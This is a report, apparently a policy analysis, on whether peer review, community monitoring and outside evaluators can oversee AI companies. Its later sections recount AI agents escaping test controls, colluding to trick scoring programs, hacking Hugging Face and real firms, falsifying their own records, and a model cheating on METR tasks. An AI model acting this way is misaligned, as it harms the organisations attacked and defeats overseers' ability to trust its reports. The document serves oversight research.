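*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, from other differences between members and non-members. It used data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001, and predicted whether a firm would join from the pressures on its other plants. For example, strict local rules in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, but shouldn't directly affect its pollution in Louisiana. On average, members reduced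 pollution per employee no more than similar non-members. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7 to 9% relative to non-members'.

The method could make the programme look worse than it was if firms moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, or better if they copied cleaner techniques from one plant to another. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign that membership helped.

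These findings contradict a more favourable account cited by the National Commission, in which leading executives successfully pressed laggards to comply. The executives may well have applied that pressure, but pollution data are better evidence of what the laggards did. The comparison with INPO suggests that a damaged reputation, a shared code and regular meetings aren't enough by themselves, though it can't show which of INPO's extra powers mattered most. Responsible Care began to require outside certification after the period these studies cover.

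### Secrecy as the price of candour

INPO originally sent its reports to every member, but it now gives each report only to the utility concerned. It shares useful lessons with other plants without naming the site. Ellis said that confidentiality had made discussions of problems more open. This is plausible, because a shift manager may not criticize her own plant if she expects a newspaper to print the criticism. Pilots report near misses more readily to NASA than to the FAA for the same reason.

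There is less evidence than people often assume that keeping reviews confidential improves conduct by encouraging candour. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) introduced confidential reports at about the same time as numerical grades and tougher language, so nobody can tell how much of the later improvement came from candour and how much from chief executives' embarrassment in front of their peers.

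Because INPO keeps its grades secret, people who live near a plant with a grade of 4 can't find out, although the chief executives of rival companies know. Outsiders also can't check whether INPO is strict enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused it of inspecting plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial. StoneTurn, working for a federal commission, couldn't speak to anyone at INPO in the six weeks it had.

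Secrecy does less harm in nuclear power than it would elsewhere because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its findings, which residents can look up. If AI companies adopted confidential peer review now, most people would have no comparable public record to consult. One compromise would be to publish the grades, keep interviews and detailed reports private, and give the regulator a copy of everything. Companies would probably argue harder over each grade, but staff could still speak freely.

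### An INPO for AI

Several authors want AI companies to copy INPO or parts of the system around it. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and takes the view that voluntary initiatives can be useful. An article in Lawfare argues that the Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. INPO has no statutory authority either, but it has been backed by other pressures that AI companies mostly do not face.

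| | INPO | Responsible Care, before outside certification | Frontier AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Nobody from outside | Outside evaluators, on terms negotiated with each company |
| Who compares members | Every chief executive sees every grade | Members discuss progress at meetings | Nobody, on a common scale |
| Insurer | Charges more for poor grades and expects membership | No role | No equivalent |
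| Regulator | Can shut a plant | Enforces pollution law separately | The EU can restrict a model; most US measures rely on disclosure, audits or fines |

AI companies are only partly exposed to one another's accidents. A catastrophe could bring strict laws for all of them, but after the Hugging Face attack California sued only OpenAI. A developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident. Utilities in 1979 mostly sold power in separate territories at regulated prices, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. They stayed in INPO after half the reactors moved into competitive markets, which suggests that competition needn't destroy this kind of organization. Still, a competitor would gain much more from a better way to train a model than from a better maintenance schedule.

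In this respect AI is more like offshore drilling, for which the National Commission considered a body like INPO in 2011. The commission noted that drilling technology varied and changed more than reactor technology, and that companies might not want competitors to see it. It recommended a safety institute anyway, but insisted that it be separate from the industry's lobbying organisation. It also thought antitrust law might be an obstacle, since competitors who agree on penalties for one another can look like a cartel.

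Newcomers can also weaken the sense of shared fate. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new kinds of reactor belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. A start-up with no working reactor has less to lose from another company's accident than a utility with ten, and new AI developers might reason the same way.

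An insurer could supply some of the missing pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, prefers a specialised mutual insurer owned by a few major developers, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Members of a mutual would want one another inspected because they would pay for one another's disasters. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, as Trout acknowledges, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring more than makes up for that. NEIL can use INPO's grades to help set premiums, but an AI insurer would first need someone who could produce reliable grades.

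The regulator may be the hardest part to copy. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by a regulator. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that his model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Under the White House accord, by contrast, a company that ignored its reviewers would mainly risk its reputation.

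Even a strong regulator can come to rely too much on peer reviewers. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, called INPO a complement to government regulation and "not a substitute" for it, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. By 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, was citing the industry's own safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections, Camacho reports. If the NRC inspects less because INPO exists, operators will have less reason to fear the consequences of ignoring INPO.

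AI companies could try a small version of INPO without waiting for an insurer or a new law. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. Agents from both companies have also escaped from test environments. Engineers from several developers could inspect one another's test environments every few months, grade them on a common scale and share all the grades with every developer's chief executive and a public authority. Companies would have less reason to refuse because the design of a secure test environment reveals relatively little about how to build a better model.

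## Whether communities correct what officials miss, as tested in field trials

People who live near an American nuclear plant can't see the grade INPO gives it, so they can't use it to press for repairs. Development researchers have run randomised trials that gave people this kind of information about a public service, or some other way to check on it, and measured whether the service improved. None of the trials involved AI, and most took place in villages where officials rarely checked services closely.

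### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

The trial that made community monitoring famous began in Uganda in 2004. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) studied 50 rural government clinics and randomly chose half to receive report cards based on a survey of local households. Villagers and clinic staff discussed their clinic's card at separate meetings, then met together and agreed on what each group would do to improve the clinic.

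A year later, villagers in the chosen areas were more involved in monitoring their clinic, and more of them used it. About a third fewer young children had died there than in the comparison areas. This was a large effect for a few meetings, but the estimate was imprecise because the trial covered only 50 clinics.

The report cards seem to have mattered, because similar meetings without them improved neither care nor health (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*).

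*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a larger trial that copied the 2004 scheme as closely as possible. It covered 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Twenty months after the first meetings, the scheme had made no measurable difference to how closely villagers monitored the centres, how often they used them or how many children died. The researchers could rule out all but very small average improvements in each of these.

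Care improved slightly. Centres with the scheme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines, and patients were a little more likely to have privacy and a clear explanation of their diagnosis. Villagers weren't putting more pressure on the staff, so the staff probably responded to the report card itself or to feeling watched. Some may have stopped selling the centre's medicines on the side, a practice that 88% of households thought was an important cause of poor service. Others may simply have ordered new stock on time.

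### Why the second trial found so little

Two possible reasons for the second trial's failure do little to explain why the first succeeded. One is that villagers in the second trial had no power to discipline health workers, but those in the first, in 2004, probably had little more. The other is that fewer than 20% of households had heard of the second trial's main meetings, but the first trial's meetings directly reached only about 6% of households.

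Raffler and colleagues think a better explanation is that Uganda had changed. Between the two trials, the death rate for children under five fell from 117 to 59 per 1,000 births. If a scheme saves lives mainly by persuading parents to take sick children to a clinic, it will save fewer once most parents already do so. The table below shows five of the six trials the researchers compare.

| Trial | Deaths of children under five per 1,000 births, when the trial began | More pressure from citizens | More use of clinics | Better care | Fewer child deaths |
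|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |

The sixth trial, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, increased clinic use, but the article is inconsistent about whether the trial reduced child deaths.

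The second Ugandan trial also provides some support for this explanation, because the scheme did reduce child deaths in the areas where the most children had been dying. This is only suggestive, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one where a treatment seems to work. Six trials are also too few to separate the effect of child mortality from the effects of other differences between countries such as Sierra Leone and Indonesia.

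Luck may also be part of the explanation. A small trial is more likely to attract attention if chance has exaggerated its effect, and a larger repeat will then tend to find a smaller one. The 2004 trial is the only one of the six reported to have increased citizens' pressure on health workers, which was how the scheme was supposed to work. In Sierra Leone, even without such pressure, more people went to the clinics and fewer children died. Meetings may therefore save lives by advertising a clinic rather than by getting citizens to monitor it.

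In the second trial, local government officials, who could discipline health workers, attended some of the meetings. Care improved nearly twice as much where they did. The officials weren't assigned at random, and they may have been more likely to attend where clinics were already improving. But health workers would have had good reason to take a meeting more seriously if these officials were present.

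### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested how well officials and villagers could each stop people stealing from road projects. The trial covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A government programme gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and a local team bought the materials and hired the workers.

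The team had to account for the money at public meetings, but few ordinary villagers attended. Javanese villagers consider it rude to go to a meeting without an invitation, and the village head, who sent the invitations, could favor his supporters.

Olken changed the supervision at random in these ways:

- In 283 villages, the team learned before construction started that government auditors would definitely inspect the project. The usual chance was about 4%.
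- In about a third of the villages, 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting went out across the village.
- In another third, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form that villagers could put in a sealed box. A member of the research staff read out a summary at the meeting.

Some villages got both an audit and one of the other changes, and some got neither.

To measure the theft, engineers took samples from ten random places on each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about pay. The researchers also built four short roads themselves to learn how much material is normally lost when nobody steals any. They then compared the estimated cost of each village's road with what the village team said it had spent.

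On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points. The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but neither the invitations nor the comment forms clearly reduced the total amount missing.

The results suggest that officials did better than villagers, but the audits also depended on villagers. The auditors were to present their findings at a public meeting, and since prosecutions were rare, a corrupt team had more reason to fear its neighbours than a court. The auditors mostly found poor procedure rather than proof of theft. The engineers had finished measuring before the final audits took place, so the reduction came from the threat of an audit, which some early visits had made credible.

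Nearly 20% of spending was still missing in villages that expected an audit. The teams there also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which an auditor looking for missing money could easily overlook.

### Why villagers protected wages but not gravel

The invitations did reduce theft of the money for wages, but not of the money for materials, which made up about three-quarters of spending. Olken suggests this is because workers had a strong personal reason to make sure they got their pay, while each villager could leave it to somebody else to complain about the materials.

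The sums make this plausible. If 24% of an $8,800 project disappeared, a typical village lost more than $2,000, or about 85 cents for each of its 2,500 adults. Few people would accuse a powerful neighbour of theft over 85 cents.

But the trial can't rule out another explanation. A worker knows what he was paid, whereas a villager walking along a new road can't tell how deep the rock is. The researchers needed engineers to find that out. Wages may therefore have been easier to protect because the theft was visible, because the victim had something to gain, or both.

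The comment forms reduced theft in villages where schoolchildren took them home, but not where the heads of hamlets and neighbourhood associations could hand them out. These local leaders may have given the forms to people who were unlikely to complain. An AI company that surveys only users chosen by its sales team could have a similar problem.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the road data and found that the invitations and forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages with no audit, but not in villages with one. They argue that people monitor a project less when they trust officials to do it. The audits may also have deterred the thefts that villagers would otherwise have stopped. In either case, Olken's average across all the villages would have hidden the effect of community monitoring where there was no audit.

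### Neighbours who share a forest or a water supply

People may monitor more willingly when they depend on what they are monitoring. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) combined randomised trials from six countries in which communities shared a forest or a source of water, so anyone who took too much left less for the others. The trials introduced regular monitoring in 400 communities and used another 347 for comparison.

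On average, communities with monitoring used less of the shared resource, and their members knew more about it and were more satisfied. The improvements were modest, but they came from trials in very different places, so they are less likely than a single trial's result to depend on one country's customs. They also show that outsiders can start useful monitoring in a community that hasn't organised it itself.

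These communities were mostly checking on themselves and their neighbours. People who learned that a well was running low could agree to draw less from it, without having to persuade an official to act. The six trials are therefore good evidence that people can look after something they share, but weak evidence that they can correct a government agency or a company.

Monitoring was much harder to establish when people couldn't see the problem. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* describes a trial in the state of Ceará, where few of the 80 communities offered monitoring took it up, despite careful preparation. Groundwater is difficult to measure, and communities were less likely to take part if their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. The researchers explored these reasons after the trial, so the reasons are less certain than the low take-up.

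### Complaints to Chinese pollution regulators

Citizens who can't correct a problem themselves can complain to someone who can. The clearest test of whether such complaints work is a nationwide trial in China, *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024).

China's largest polluters have to monitor their emissions continuously, and the readings are public. Volunteers working with the researchers looked for firms that broke the limits, and a random draw determined the response to each firm. For some firms, nobody complained. For others, a volunteer complained privately, for instance by contacting the regulator or the firm. For a third group, a volunteer complained to the regulator publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media site.

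Public complaints reduced later violations by about 62%, while private ones had a much smaller effect. The researchers also added likes and shares to randomly chosen public posts, and regulators put more effort into those cases. Complaints about some firms didn't seem to make regulators neglect others. If they had, the volunteers might only have shifted pollution from some firms to others.

The regulators learned very little from the complaints that they couldn't have learned from their own data. They mainly lacked a reason to act on the evidence, and a public complaint made a known violation more embarrassing to ignore. Publicity may have helped in the same way after the *Gender Shades* audit of face analysis.

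The data on violations came from the firms' own monitors, so a firm could have responded partly by tampering with the readings. The researchers also organised the volunteers, so the trial doesn't show whether enough people would keep complaining for years without encouragement. And officials in Brussels or Sacramento may respond differently from Chinese officials who fear that their superiors will notice public anger.

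### What carries over to AI

The trials suggest that monitoring works best when ordinary people can see the fault, their report reaches somebody with the power to correct it, and the person reporting has something to gain. But this pattern comes from comparing trials that differed in many other ways, and no trial randomized all three conditions.

The evidence is strongest that power matters. Government audits reduced theft in Java, and Chinese regulators could punish the firms that volunteers complained about. Raffler and colleagues cite a study in which Ugandan politicians did better work after voters received information about their performance, but only where elections were competitive. The private complaints in China show that power isn't enough by itself. The evidence that visibility matters comes mainly from the studies of groundwater in Brazil and roads in Java.

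Personal gain is the most doubtful of the three. The Javanese wages fit it well, but the Chinese volunteers had no obvious personal stake in the firms they reported. Somebody had organised them, and that may be a good substitute for personal gain when each victim loses too little to bother reporting.

These findings apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy is closest for errors that users can see. Suppose a city's chatbot gives a woman the wrong deadline for claiming a benefit, and she loses a payment. She notices when the money doesn't arrive and can get it back by complaining, much like a road worker who hasn't received his wages. Her complaint should also help other claimants if the office that receives it can have the chatbot corrected. If the office can only apologise and pay her, the chatbot will keep giving people the wrong date.

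A hidden bias is more like the missing gravel. A rejected job applicant knows that she didn't get an interview, but not whether the software rejects people like her more often. This may help explain why New York City received so few complaints about hiring tools. Somebody has to pool many cases to see the bias. If the software rejects 30% of the qualified applicants from one group and 20% from another, researchers would need results for about 290 qualified applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

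The Ugandan report cards pooled people's experiences in this way, but villagers in the larger trial didn't act on them. The Chinese trial suggests a more promising arrangement, in which the law would make companies publish their software's selection rates in a standard form, and volunteers would look for bad rates and complain publicly to a regulator. Companies would have to report the rates honestly, and the regulator would need the power to act on bad ones, which New York City's audit law doesn't give it.

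The trials offer almost no support for relying on communities to find a failure inside an AI laboratory. If a model deceives its developers during training, no user sees it, and the laboratory would have to both write and receive any report. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents because it was the victim. The nearest equivalent to the Javanese road workers would be the laboratory's employees, who may see the fault themselves. Unlike the road workers, who were protecting their wages when they spoke up, these employees may lose theirs by doing so.

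Laboratories therefore need auditors for such failures, but the Javanese data raise the question of whether auditors would make everyone else less watchful. Some users might stop reporting faults if they heard that independent experts were working inside OpenAI. The danger is probably smaller than in Java, where auditors and villagers were looking for the same missing money. An evaluator who studies whether a model could sabotage its developer won't notice that a city's chatbot has the wrong deadline, so the woman who lost her payment has as much reason to complain as before.

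## Whether reviewers can keep pace with AI systems

Auditors inside an AI laboratory may see failures that users can't, but they have to interpret the evidence before it becomes outdated. Reviewers in older fields have had more time. INPO's inspectors return to much the same reactor every two years, and each doctor in the Ontario study could read all 319 patient reports. An AI company may change a model or the software around it any week, and its agents can write more in a few days than one person could read in a career. Models can also detect some tests and behave differently during them, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be for a valve or a drug.

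### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. They were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

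OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August and published their findings on 26 August.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored them. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

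OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. The investigators also had to leave aside how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

Even within those limits, they didn't have most of the relevant records until their third visit.

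| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | About 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Slightly more than 90% |

The investigators found the gap by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those. When they repeated this with the larger collection, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent. Other auditors could copy this method, because it tests whether a company has handed over enough without relying on the company's word.

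It still depends on the list of messages being complete. By 19 July, agents had gained control of the computers that held the messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered much, but couldn't rule it out.

The extra visits added detail and also changed the findings. On the third, the investigators learned that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If the inquiry had ended after the two days OpenAI originally planned, the public would probably not have learned that agents could do this.

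### What went wrong when AI read the records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Suppose they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each transcript and about 65 working years to read all 1,300.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, and used about $400,000 of free credits. They searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves but didn't have time to read all the analysis either.

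Wijk and colleagues describe several errors:

- One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- The agents often accepted the attackers' own view of what they were doing. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description. The agent that summarised this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second agent thought the first might have made it sound too worrying, partly because the other attackers had approved it.

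Wijk told the reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. Greenblatt wrote that it was often "wrong, overconfident" or hard to understand, as Mother Jones reports.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice of independent reader, because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

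The human investigators made mistakes too. Until their third visit, they thought a word in many of the messages referred to a project phase, when it was an agent's name. They corrected that error after more time with the evidence, which might also have helped correct many of the AI's errors.

The findings therefore vary in reliability. The message counts are the most reliable, because a program can count messages and the investigators could check the result. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on an AI model's classification of each transcript. The accounts of why particular agents acted as they did are weaker still, since the investigators often had only an AI summary of them. The investigators thought that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar inquiry in six days without AI.

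### A measurement that ran from 11 to over 270 hours

Reviewers also struggle with evidence much tidier than the Hugging Face transcripts. METR measures AI models' abilities by time horizon, the length of task a model is likely to complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

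How evaluators treat cheating can change their estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If evaluators count cheating as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is probably shorter than 20 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is probably longer. If they exclude the four tasks, the model has solved three out of six, and its horizon is about 20 hours.

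For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got these results:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest figure could understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The highest includes credit for finding loopholes, which is a different skill, though a worrying one in a model that might attack other computers.

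METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgment may well be right, but METR's own test provided little of the evidence for it.

More human review can help. GPT-5.4 at first seemed to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after people checked its successes for cheating, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). However, people have to repeat these checks for every new model, and the checks don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

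A result also depends on how much computing the evaluator can afford. In a cyberattack test by Britain's AI Security Institute, letting AI systems use ten times as many tokens improved their performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test showed only the minimum the systems could do. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the budget along with the exact model, tools and safeguards they tested, because a result may not hold for a different combination.

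Harder tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a realistic cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, at least four times what Brundage and colleagues estimated for a whole basic audit.

Even a fall in visible misbehaviour could be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Tests just before release couldn't rule out that possibility.

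### Tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar accidents. It found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). All three happened in exercises run by Irregular, an outside company Anthropic used for evaluations.

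According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test computers, so the models could reach the internet. In one case, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real internet address. Claude broke into the real company instead and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another case, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

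Horne (2026) explains in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not need to break out of a sealed environment because its environment was never properly sealed. The earliest run dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the fault until July.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. That is rare, but at the same rate a company doing a million runs would expect about 21 incidents. The rate at other companies could be much higher or lower, because it depends on how carefully they isolate their tests. By the end of August, METR (2026) had found no evidence that agents in its own evaluations had hacked anyone, although it had only done an initial scan.

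These accidents complicate the case for more outside testing. Each new evaluator may add a test environment that somebody can misconfigure, and the tests that reveal the most about a model's hacking ability are also the most dangerous if the model escapes. But Anthropic's accidents had an ordinary cause, which someone would probably have found in minutes by trying to reach the internet from the test computers before the exercise began. An accident like OpenAI's is harder to prevent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that stronger isolation and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

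### Too few evaluators and too little time

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of people qualified to evaluate frontier AI. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public sources such as LinkedIn and identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. That is about 3% of the four companies' combined workforce, which Glass.ai estimated at more than 11,000. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low but wouldn't provide their own.

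According to the film *The AI Doc*, cited by Tom's Guide, fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, while more than 20,000 work on artificial general intelligence. The safety figure depends on how safety work is defined. Neither figure counts outside evaluators separately, but evaluators mostly need the same skills as these workers, and AI companies can usually pay more.

The more reviewers try to cover, the more serious the shortage is. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI needs six people for four months, or two years of one person's work. If five developers each had four assessments of that size every year, the assessments would require about 40 full-time evaluators. That is few compared with the companies' 11,000 staff, but a fifth of the film's 200.

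Full audits would need a wider range of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. So training more specialists in model behaviour wouldn't be enough, as audit teams would also need people who understand chips, training data and computer security. Chiodo also thinks that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, unless they can talk to the people who wrote the documents.

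Demand for independent review is growing too. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and Illinois will require audits from 2027.

Existing evaluators also can't always use their time well. Some told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks to study a model before its release. They may have to share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. A developer can improve access much faster than anyone can train an evaluator. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute in just over two weeks. Chan thinks short deadlines and poor access result from a voluntary system in which testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

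### Four ways to keep up

One response is to keep evaluators inside the company permanently, so that they don't have to learn how it stores its records at the start of each inquiry. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research had deep access to OpenAI's monitoring system, but they assessed it as it stood on 21 July while the company was expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Six METR employees have a longer-term arrangement at Anthropic, but it began only in October 2026, too recently to show whether it makes reviews faster.

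METR estimates that fully investigating an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. An investigation that starts from scratch may therefore end after the company has moved on to its next model.

Evaluators can also let AI do most of the reading and have people check its work. The Hugging Face inquiry tried this, and it worked well where there was a right answer to compare against, but worst for judgements about deception. For example, AI agents helped to reconstruct when each action in the transcripts had happened, and when OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

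Random checks would show how often the AI is wrong, but they can easily miss a rare event. Suppose people reread 300 passages that the AI had called harmless and agreed with it every time. They could be about 95% confident that it was wrong about fewer than 1% of such passages. In a million such passages, there could still be nearly 10,000 mistakes, and one of them might be the start of an attack. Evaluators could reduce the risk by having models from two or three developers read the same records and concentrating on passages where the models disagree. The Hugging Face investigators relied on OpenAI's models, so their inquiry doesn't show how much this would help.

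A third reply is to put expiry dates on findings, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Some reviewers already do part of this by tying their findings to a date. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, applied to the models the company had on 15 July. But readers got its conclusion 113 days after that date, and nothing obliged Anthropic to treat its newer models as unreviewed. No frontier developer appears to have accepted an expiry date that would require this.

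An expiry date for each review would be easy to set and would stop companies from citing reviews of models they had since replaced. It would also expose the shortage of evaluators. If an assessment takes four months and its conclusion expires after three, a company that commissions assessments one at a time will spend at least a quarter of the year without a valid review.

The remaining response is to train more evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture's planned spending on AI safety could pay for many of them, and New York's new research centre may train some who don't depend on the companies. But experienced specialists take years to train, and by the end of 2026 neither effort had run long enough to show results.

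If these measures work, the delay between an event and a public finding should shrink. The Hugging Face report came out 46 days after the attack began, which was quick enough to be useful before the next generation of models. But a fast review can be careless, so evaluators would also have to measure accuracy. They could repeat a planted-fault test with 50 invented incidents each time a company introduced a new model, and count how many the reviewers found within a fixed number of weeks. If reviewers found 60% for one model and about the same for the next few, they would be keeping up. A fall to 40% would be slightly too large to attribute to chance, and would mean they were falling behind even if they had more staff and published longer reports.
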